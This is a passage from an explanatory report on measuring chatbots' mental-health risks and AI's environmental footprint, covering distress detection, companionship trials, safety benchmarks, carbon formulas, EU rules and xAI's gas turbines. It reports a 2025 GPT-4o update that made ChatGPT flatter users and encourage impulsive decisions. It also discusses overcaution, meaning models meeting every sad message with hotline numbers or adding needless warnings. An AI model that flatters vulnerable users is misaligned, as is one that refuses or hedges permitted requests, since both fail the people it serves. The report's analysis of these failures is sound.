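|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,080,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% | 120,000 |
| Two independent checks | 972,000 | 80,000 | 92% | 228,000 |

In practice the errors would overlap, because both checks could wrongly flag a novelist writing a suicide scene. The second check also nearly doubles the number of people missed.

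False flags can also distort estimates of how common distress is. Suppose 0.06% of users were in distress, and a better detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. An uncorrected count would still put the share at about 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can change its figures significantly, and it accepts some false positives to find more of the people at risk.

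### The update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT, in Roth's words, "too agreeable, even in potentially harmful situations". It flattered users, supported their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. In trials before the launch, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

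Nobody measured how those few days affected users' mental health, but the case shows that approval ratings can miss replies that the developer considers unsafe. A person in a manic episode may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praises their plan to spend their savings.

A later experiment suggests that approval is misleading even in less dramatic cases. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Developers usually train on ratings of single conversations, so they would overestimate how much people want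 a chatbot that acts like a friend.

### Loneliness and the direction of cause

In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use affected social life, or something else explains both.

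Following the same people over time helps a little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original users (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

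*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or open).

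The assigned conditions made little difference. After allowing for time spent, people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than those who used text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open ones, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. The effects on loneliness had coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

People who used ChatGPT longest each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and this is the more widely quoted result. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how people scored at the start but did not assign them to long or short use, so this is again only an association. Across the whole group, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly. No group went without a chatbot for comparison, so the season could explain both changes.

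Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the design choice that worries critics. They assigned 2,028 British adults to have a short conversation every weekday for four weeks with versions of their model ranging from cold to very warm. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the conversations ended. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the typical 2025 model was fairly close to that level.

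After a month, the warmer models had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People assigned to emotional topics ended 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics, a very small difference.

An average this close to zero can hide serious harm to a small share of users. If a chatbot made one user in 1,000 worse by two standard deviations, a severe decline, the average would change by 0.002 standard deviations. That is far too little for this trial to detect, but at ChatGPT's size 800,000 people would be affected.

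In the trial, about 23% of participants became sadder to leave the model while liking it less, which may be a warning sign. One more person followed this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 given a warm version for emotional conversations instead of a cold one for politics. A developer could track this pattern in long-term tests, although it isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

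### Trials in which chatbots helped

Other experiments have found benefits. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites work in which structured mental health chatbots reduced anxiety and improved wellbeing, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several more studies:

- Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.
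- College students assigned a wellness chatbot for six weeks had better wellbeing than students who didn't get one.
- Daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had briefly met in person.

These results are compatible with the British trial, which tested a general-purpose model on the general population. A chatbot designed for a specific problem may help people who have that problem, and a warm conversation can briefly improve someone's mood without changing how they feel a month later. In the British trial, the warmer models improved mood right after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the month.

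None of these trials shows what happens to a child who talks to a chatbot for hours every night. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The heaviest user spent 28 minutes a day on it, less than a quarter of the two hours that California's Adam's Law will allow children by default. Researchers cannot ethically run a trial of such heavy use on vulnerable children, so much of the evidence on the most serious harms will probably keep coming from individual cases and observational studies.

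### Independent test sets

Outside researchers have built their own tests, usually with one AI model playing a distressed user and another grading the replies. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compares its test with two earlier ones.

| Test set | Risks covered | Conversation | Judge | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Suicide | 20 turns | Automated, checked against clinicians | Three |
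| SIM-VAIL | 30 profiles of vulnerable or difficult users | Up to ten turns, ending when the model fails | Automated, checked against clinicians | Nine chatbots |
| K-Bench | Suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse | Up to 20 turns | GPT-4o, checked against six clinicians | 33 models in 125 configurations |

K-Bench has 200 simulated users, 40 of whom are not at risk. In September 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score for clinical judgement and exploring risk, 96.11, and the lowest was 52.39. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

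Almost every model sounded supportive, but they differed widely in whether they asked the questions a clinician would ask, such as how immediate the danger is and what is keeping the person safe, with scores ranging from 22 to 93. A model that replies warmly to someone in danger but never asks whether they have a plan could easily impress the user and still miss an emergency.

A good score for one setup of a model may not carry over to another. Instructing a model to behave therapeutically lowered its combined score in 37 of 61 comparisons, and letting it reason for longer lowered the score in 21 of 30. Most of these changes were small, but a company should still test the exact configuration it will release.

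Vowels and colleagues report that their judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. The judge seems about as reliable as one clinician, although they conclude that it is more consistent than individual clinicians. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because matching a consensus is easier than matching another individual. By the formula used above for OpenAI's clinicians, people who agree with each other 89.4% of the time would each match the consensus about 94.4% of the time. A judge this reliable is still useful for grading 25,000 conversations. Clinicians agreed less often, about 66% of the time, on how severe a suicide risk was.

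The choice of AI judge also matters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) tested AI judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis, using seven criteria developed with clinicians. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human consensus and 1 is perfect agreement, the best judge scored 0.75 and the worst 0.56. A majority vote of several judges scored 0.74, no better than the best single judge.

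### Why a good reply doesn't make a relationship safe

Someone who exchanges 20 messages a day with a chatbot for six months receives about 3,650 replies, more than 180 times as many as in a 20-turn K-Bench conversation. If one reply in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply would be about 2% in the K-Bench conversation and more than 97% over the six months. This calculation assumes that replies are independent, but a model that has begun to go along with a delusion may keep doing so.

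As with companion chatbots, harm can build up without any single bad reply. The warm models in the British trial increased attachment through ordinary friendliness, which a test of one conversation would miss.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) criticises a group of 2025 test sets for this gap and for testing models directly instead of the companion apps people use. Those apps add their own instructions and may be designed to keep users engaged. K-Bench shares both limitations, and it doesn't measure whether anyone feels better or seeks help afterwards.

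OpenAI has begun to address risks that emerge over several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. That could be a rise from 36% to 50% or from 68% to 95%. The notes cover self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't identify a user who is gradually becoming dependent on the chatbot.

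### Privacy, choice and access to help

Scanning for distress intrudes on users' privacy, and false flags do more harm when a company takes stronger action in response. If a company relied only on the hypothetical detector above and alerted a relative after every flag, it would send 8 million false alerts a week. Mistakenly changing the tone of a reply does much less harm.

Most flags in OpenAI's system affect only how ChatGPT replies. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI explained that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although human reviewers could refer cases involving an imminent threat to other people. In February 2026 it announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact, who is notified when the user may need support. Choosing the contact in advance gives users some control over who learns about a crisis,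 but the feature doesn't help people who have nobody to name.

The safety summaries are harder to reconcile with privacy because they record very sensitive information. In OpenAI's evaluations, they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. Users would be better protected if they could read and correct the summaries, but someone planning self-harm could then delete the warning.

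Protecting users can also mean overriding what they want. In September 2025, OpenAI began switching emotional conversations to a different model partway through, and many users objected. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". Telling users without waiting to be asked would have respected their choice more. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the decision to concern about users' emotional dependence on the model. Losing it may itself have distressed those users.

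There is good evidence that how people rate emotional support from an AI depends on whether they chose it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whatever they had wanted at first. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, apparently the same trial of 981 people, daily personal conversations shifted preferences away from humans.

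Continued use therefore doesn't prove that a design respects what people want, since the design helped to create the preference. A reasonable answer is to make the default do less to encourage a relationship and let adults choose a warmer tone. Participants in the British trial found the colder models more engaging as the month went on, so a colder default might reduce user satisfaction less than developers fear.

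Too much caution can also harm people. Someone who can't afford a therapist or has nobody to call at 3 a.m. may get real comfort from a chatbot, but not if the model answers every sad message with a hotline number. OpenAI measures how often its models refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary warnings, and reports that GPT-6 Astra does so less often than its predecessors. Vowels and colleagues support careful use of the best models for low-risk emotional support, but they point out that a general-purpose chatbot usually can't confirm where a user is, contact local services or find out whether help arrived. A service that offers such support needs a person who can do those things in an emergency.

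## The environment: from a duty of care to an energy figure

Most AI safety texts name the environment as something AI must not harm, but few set a limit on that harm. Japan's guidelines use a weaker verb for the environment than for the human body, and the EU AI Act leaves most environmental protection to voluntary codes.

Environmental harm is hard to attribute to anyone. When a robot arm injures a particular worker, the company that installed it can slow it down. A short chatbot reply causes roughly a gram or less of carbon dioxide emissions, which mix with everyone else's. The developer chose the size of the model, the provider chose the data centre, a utility burned the gas, and a chip factory used electricity years earlier. Nobody can trace a flood to any of them, so there are no injuries to compare with a criterion like the mushroom app's one poisoning in ten years.

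Because electricity is easy to meter, engineers have tried to express the duty of care as a figure for energy used or carbon emitted per unit of work.

### The carbon formula

The best-known method is the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, which ISO/IEC (2024) adopted as the international standard ISO/IEC 21031. It gives software a score:

SCI = ((E × I) + M) / R

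| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| E | Electricity used by the hardware, including machines reserved for the software but idle | kWh |
| I | Carbon intensity of the electricity in the region where the software runs | grams of CO₂e per kWh |
| M | Embodied emissions, meaning the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware | grams of CO₂e |
| R | Functional unit, such as a prompt, a user or a training run | number of units |

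CO₂e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases on one scale. To find M, an engineer multiplies the hardware's total embodied emissions by the share of its life and the share of its capacity that the software reserves. In the specification's example, making a device that lasts four years emits 1,000 kg, so an hour's use accounts for about 28 grams. For software that reserves a quarter of the device for that hour, M would be about 7 grams.

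The Green Software Foundation excludes "market-based measures" from I and M. These include carbon offsets, renewable energy certificates and contracts to buy clean power. A company can lower its score by using less electricity, fewer machines or a cleaner grid, but not by buying certificates.

Under the standard, a lower score is better, and zero is impossible. Whoever calculates the score chooses the functional unit and the system boundary, and must disclose both. Like ISO 14971 for medical devices, the standard requires a company to show how it made its assessment but doesn't set a limit on what is acceptable.

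### One prompt, several carbon figures

Google has published the most detailed measurements from a working AI service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, supporting processors and memory 0.06, idle backup machines 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02.

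To convert this into carbon, one has to choose a value for I. The grids that supply Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kWh in 2024. After crediting its purchases of clean energy, Google counts only 94. The embodied emissions come to about 0.010 grams per prompt. With the grid figure, the calculation for one prompt is

0.00024 kWh × 345 g/kWh + 0.010 g = 0.093 g.

Other choices give other answers for the same prompt.

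| What is counted | At 94 g/kWh | At 345 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips only (0.14 Wh) | 0.013 g | 0.048 g |
| All machines and overhead (0.24 Wh) | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| All machines and overhead, plus making the hardware | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |

The highest figure is seven times the lowest. Google publishes 0.03 grams, rounded from the 0.033 in the bottom row, but only the right-hand column follows the ISO/IEC rule on electricity.

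Both columns can be defended. A wind farm that exists only because Google agreed to buy its power does reduce emissions, and a score that ignores it gives companies less reason to sign such contracts. But buying a certificate from an old wind farm doesn't reduce emissions, and a solar farm in another region can't power a prompt at midnight. Publishing both figures seems fairest. Elsworth and colleagues give both carbon factors, so readers can calculate the second figure themselves.

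Hardware accounts for a larger share of emissions on a cleaner grid. At 30 grams per kWh, the electricity for the prompt would account for 0.007 grams and the machines for 0.010, so a provider in a country with mostly hydroelectric or nuclear power would reduce emissions more by keeping its servers longer than by saving electricity.

Even the figure of 0.093 grams is incomplete, because Elsworth and colleagues left out training. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) puts inference, or running a finished model, at up to 90% of a model's life-cycle energy, while an older Google figure for all its machine learning was about 60%. If training accounted for the rest, including it would raise the energy per prompt from 0.24 Wh to between 0.27 and 0.40 Wh.

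A billion such prompts a day would use 240 MWh, an average draw of 10 megawatts (MW). They would emit about 93 tonnes of CO₂e a day using the grid emissions figure, or 33 tonnes after crediting clean energy purchases.

A billion real prompts would probably use more, because 0.24 Wh is a median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose the median because a few very demanding prompts pull the mean upwards. The median describes a typical prompt well but is a poor basis for estimating a total. If nine prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the tenth uses 20 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh but the mean is 2.2 Wh, and a billion prompts a day would draw an average of 92 MW.

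### Mistral's life-cycle study

In *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), the French developer Mistral AI tried to count all the environmental impacts of its model Mistral Large 2, from the manufacture of the servers onwards. The company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results.

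| Impact | Total to January 2025 | One 400-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes CO₂e | 1.14 g |
| Water consumed | 281,000 m³ | 45 mL |
| Materials, as antimony equivalent | 660 kg | 0.16 mg |

A token is a word or part of a word, so 400 tokens make roughly a page of text. The unit for materials measures how much mining depletes scarce resources, relative to the metal antimony. By Mistral's conversion factors, 660 kg of antimony equivalent corresponds to mining about 280 kg of gold. Electricity caused most of the greenhouse gas emissions, while manufacturing equipment caused most of the material depletion. A provider that reports only energy therefore leaves out most of the damage from mining.

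It is unclear whether the totals cover training alone or also 18 months of use. Mistral calls them the footprint of training "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* takes them to include both, while other readers have attributed them to training alone. Mistral released Large 2 only in July 2024, so the public can't have used it for 18 months by January 2025. The ambiguity matters because, at the published 1.14 grams per reply, 20,400 tonnes equals the emissions of about 18 billion replies. If the total covers only training and the model went on to write that many replies, including training would double the footprint of each.

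Mistral AI calls the study a first approximation and says it had to estimate the impact of making the chips because no reliable inventory exists. Carbone 4 describes the hardware's share as significant but hard to measure precisely. Chip manufacturers could supply the missing data more easily than any AI developer.

Mistral's 1.14 grams is about 35 times Google's 0.033. But Mistral used the carbon intensity of local grids, and when Google's figure is calculated the same way, the ratio falls to 12. Mistral also measured a reply of fixed length, whereas Google took the median across users' prompts. Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, probably in part because it covers more. Google's 0.26 mL includes only the cooling of its own data centres.

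### Long reasoning and agents

Both studies describe a short question and a short answer. Many models now reason at length before answering, and agents work through a task in many steps, calling other software.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares models on benchmarks that include AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for schools. Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, a correct answer used between 1.5 and 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware. These figures count only the energy used by the GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation. Even so, the highest is about 200 times the energy of Google's median prompt, and the lowest is about six times.

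Long reasoning uses more energy mainly because the model generates more tokens. In tests reported in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), extended thinking increased the number of tokens per problem by 21% to 75%, while the energy per token changed by less than 1%.

With agents, the energy per token changes too. In the same tests, an agent working through tasks one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server answering many users at once. The GPUs sat idle while the agent waited for its tools, and the agent had to process a growing record of its earlier steps. These are two extremes, and a provider that runs many agents on one server should use much less energy per token.

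Token counts are therefore a poor substitute for metering electricity. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that ranking models by token count puts 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) gives an example in which the coding agent that used the fewest tokens used the most energy. Companies usually bill by the token, so a deployer that compares agents by their invoices may choose the less efficient one.

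*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a November 2026 review, describes the energy use of agents as still largely unexplored and suggests measuring energy per successful task. In the carbon formula, R would then be the number of successful tasks. Suppose one agent uses 20 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another uses 30 Wh and succeeds nine times in ten. The first uses less energy per attempt, but it averages 40 Wh per success, compared with about 33 Wh for the second.

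### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

| Source | Unit | Counts | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median text prompt, 0.24 Wh | Chips, supporting machines, idle capacity, cooling | Training, external networks, users' devices |
| Mistral AI | 400-token reply, 1.14 g CO₂e | Electricity at the local grid's intensity, manufacture of hardware | Users' devices; any share of training |
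| *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* | Correct answer in mathematics, 1.5 to 50 Wh | GPUs | The rest of the server, cooling, training |

The units and boundaries differ in every row, and Mistral did not publish an energy figure per reply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used about 0.34 Wh. Although this is 40% higher than Google's figure, ChatGPT could be more efficient than Gemini or much less efficient, because Google gave a median, while Altman gave an average and did not explain what he had counted.

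Differences in method alone can produce large gaps between energy figures. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurements of one open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that imply about 0.3 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt. Since two teams can differ about sixfold on the same model, the twelvefold gap between Google and Mistral is weak evidence of which company runs the cleaner service.

Comparisons within a single study are more useful, because the researchers give every model the same task and use the same meter. But these comparisons still can't show how much energy a model uses in a commercial data centre. Some public benchmarks send the model one request at a time, which makes comparison easy but leaves idle capacity that a busy provider would use.

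Mistral proposes that developers publish two figures, the total impact of training and the impact of each additional use. This would help buyers if every developer used the same method. Otherwise, requiring the figures would reward developers who counted the fewest sources of impact.

### What European law requires

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing power used. The developer provides the document to the AI Office or national authorities on request, so the public and deployers don't see it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

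The code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show compliance, includes a more specific form for them to fill in. Signatories enter the training energy in megawatt-hours and explain how they measured or estimated it. For inference, they enter the amount of computation needed for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, rather than the energy used. The measurements of agents suggest that computation and energy use can diverge widely once a model is in use.

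These documentation duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to document older ones. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can request a model's training energy figure and fine a developer that has none, but the Act sets no limit on that energy use.

A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report every year on their energy and water use, reuse of waste heat and share of renewable power. The results go into a European database, which publishes totals by country rather than figures for each site. The EU designed this reporting as the first phase of a common rating scheme, and the Commission planned to propose the ratings in 2026.

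A rating would help a deployer choose between data centres but not between models. One common measure divides a data centre's total electricity use by the electricity that reaches its computers. Google's data centres average 1.09, meaning that cooling and other overhead add only 9% to the electricity the computers use. If Google replaced a model with one that used ten times as much energy per answer, the ratio would barely change.

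Some national laws do set limits. As passed in 2023, Germany's Energy Efficiency Act required data centres that open from July 2026 to keep the ratio of their total energy use to the energy used by their computing equipment at or below 1.2. An inspector can check this with two electricity meters. The rule limits wasted energy, but not the amount of computing done in the building.

| Who | Duty | Who sees the result | Limit |
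|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document energy consumption | Authorities, on request | None |
| Signatory of the code of practice | State training energy in MWh, and computation for a benchmark task | Authorities, on request | None |
| Operator of a data centre of 500 kW or more | Report energy, water, heat and renewables every year | Authorities; the public sees totals | None at EU level |
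| Deployer | No energy duty under the AI Act | – | None |

Standards could supply a common method. The AI Act calls for standards on reducing the energy use of high-risk systems and on developing general-purpose models efficiently, and the Commission must report on progress by August 2028. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared under the Act, and it covered quality management. In 2025, ISO and IEC published a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI, but it sets no requirements. The engineering society IEEE has been drafting a standard for measuring AI's environmental impact, and the Green Software Foundation has worked on an AI version of its formula.

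Until one of these becomes binding, a deployer's best tool is probably its contract. A hospital or a city can ask bidders to report the energy used per successful task on a sample of its own work, including the energy for cooling and idle machines. Mistral similarly recommends that public bodies consider model size and efficiency when they buy.

### The gas turbines at xAI's data centres

The carbon formula covers only greenhouse gases. A gas turbine also emits nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Pollution controls may make nearby air much cleaner without improving the turbine's carbon score. American law regulates these pollutants through permits, tonnages and daily fines, which apply to a data centre's power plant as to any other.

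xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. More than 30 temporary gas turbines helped to power it, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The company relied on an exemption for equipment that stays less than a year. On 2 July 2025, the county health department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines, with a catalytic system to remove nitrogen oxides. The department maintained that xAI had met all the rules, as the Tri-State Defender also reported.

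xAI promised in a statement to the television station WREG that the plant would be the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The civil rights organisation NAACP and a local environmental group appealed against the permit. xAI told WREG that it had already decommissioned the temporary turbines and was running only permitted ones. In December 2025, the county's air pollution board voted six to one to end the appeal. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous annotated brief on the case, reports that the board considered the dispute moot once the temporary turbines were gone, so it never decided whether xAI had needed a permit for them.

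By then xAI was using turbines at a second site, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. The NAACP (2026) alleges in its complaint that the company installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit.

| | Memphis, Colossus 1 | Southaven, for Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines without a permit | More than 30, since removed | 27, according to the complaint |
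| Permit for permanent turbines | 15, July 2025 | 41, March 2026 |
| Potential nitrogen oxides a year | 87 tons from the 15 permitted turbines | More than 1,700 tons from the 27 unpermitted ones |
| Challenge | Appeal ended, December 2025 | Lawsuit continues; permit appealed |

The Memphis figure for nitrogen oxides comes from the anonymous brief, and the Southaven figure from *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP. That is about 6 tons per turbine in Memphis and 63 in Southaven. The turbines aren't identical, but the tenfold difference gives an idea of what a permit with pollution controls can achieve. Both figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measurements. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a higher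 allegation for Southaven, of more than 5,000 tons a year.

xAI's defence is that it did what the regulator told it. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental agency informed the company that turbines on trailers were mobile and temporary, and therefore exempt. The company also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side, as Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs reply that federal law requires a permit before a major source of pollution runs, whatever a state agency says. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from a primary school.

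The court has sided with the plaintiffs so far. On 19 October 2026, it rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the agency had told xAI its view, but held that the court was not bound by it and that the turbines did not qualify as mobile sources. She also rejected the argument that lawsuits by citizens' groups under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional.

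The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't order xAI to shut down any equipment or pay any money. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost up to $45 million. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for the year would be $1.2 billion, although courts can impose much less.

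xAI has a fair complaint about being sued over something a regulator had approved, and a judge could reasonably take that into account when setting a penalty. It is a weaker argument against fitting the controls, because the people living nearby breathe the same air whoever made the mistake.

Outsiders can check whether a company meets this duty in a way they can't check an AI company's carbon figure. Earthjustice's case page has thermal drone images of unpermitted turbines running, and anyone can count the turbines and compare the number with the permits. The harm is also local enough for particular people to sue over it, whereas the carbon from the same turbines affects everyone a little. At full output and an assumed 550 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, 495 MW of turbines would emit about 2.4 million tonnes a year, more than 100 times the total in Mistral's study. The lawsuit still centres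 on smog and toxic pollutants.

### Whether efficiency reduces the total

An energy score per prompt doesn't limit total energy use, because the number of prompts can grow, whereas a permit in tons per year limits the emissions of the whole plant. Critics argue that greater efficiency can even raise total energy use, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect.

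Google's figures are consistent with that argument. Energy use for the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, from about 8 Wh to 0.24 Wh, mainly because of better models. Yet Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, according to its environmental report. With clean energy purchases credited, the carbon per kWh fell from 135 to 94 grams, so emissions from that electricity fell by about 12%. Based on the local grids alone, the carbon per kWh fell only from 366 to 345 grams, so emissions rose by about 20%.

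This doesn't prove a rebound, which would require evidence that lower energy use per prompt caused the extra demand. Google's electricity also powers search, video and cloud customers, and demand for AI might have grown just as fast if each prompt had still used 8 Wh. But the figures show that total energy use can rise even when use per prompt falls sharply. The move to longer tasks could also raise the total, since one open model needed 50 Wh for a correct answer in mathematics, six times what Gemini's median prompt used before the improvement.

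A second objection is that AI may save more emissions than it causes. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by the equivalent of about 5% of the energy sector's total in 2035. That is several times the 300 million tonnes a year it expected from data centres' electricity use in its main scenario. Individual uses have some experimental support. Aircraft condensation trails warm the climate, and in a 2023 trial by Google and American Airlines, pilots on 70 flights reduced them by 54% by using AI forecasts to avoid the air where they form.

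However, the agency's 5% is a potential saving, and the agency warned that nothing yet ensured that companies would adopt these applications widely. AI can also increase emissions, for instance by making oil exploration cheaper or by drawing passengers from trains into robotaxis. AI is already using electricity, while most of the savings depend on what other industries do.

The carbon formula doesn't let a provider subtract emissions that its product helps others avoid. That seems right for a score meant to improve software. If a chatbot helps an airline save fuel, that doesn't justify running the chatbot's servers less efficiently. A government deciding whether to approve a new data centre should consider both the centre's own emissions and how much it reduces emissions elsewhere, compared with what would have happened without AI. It could also cap the site's total emissions, regardless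 of how many prompts people send.
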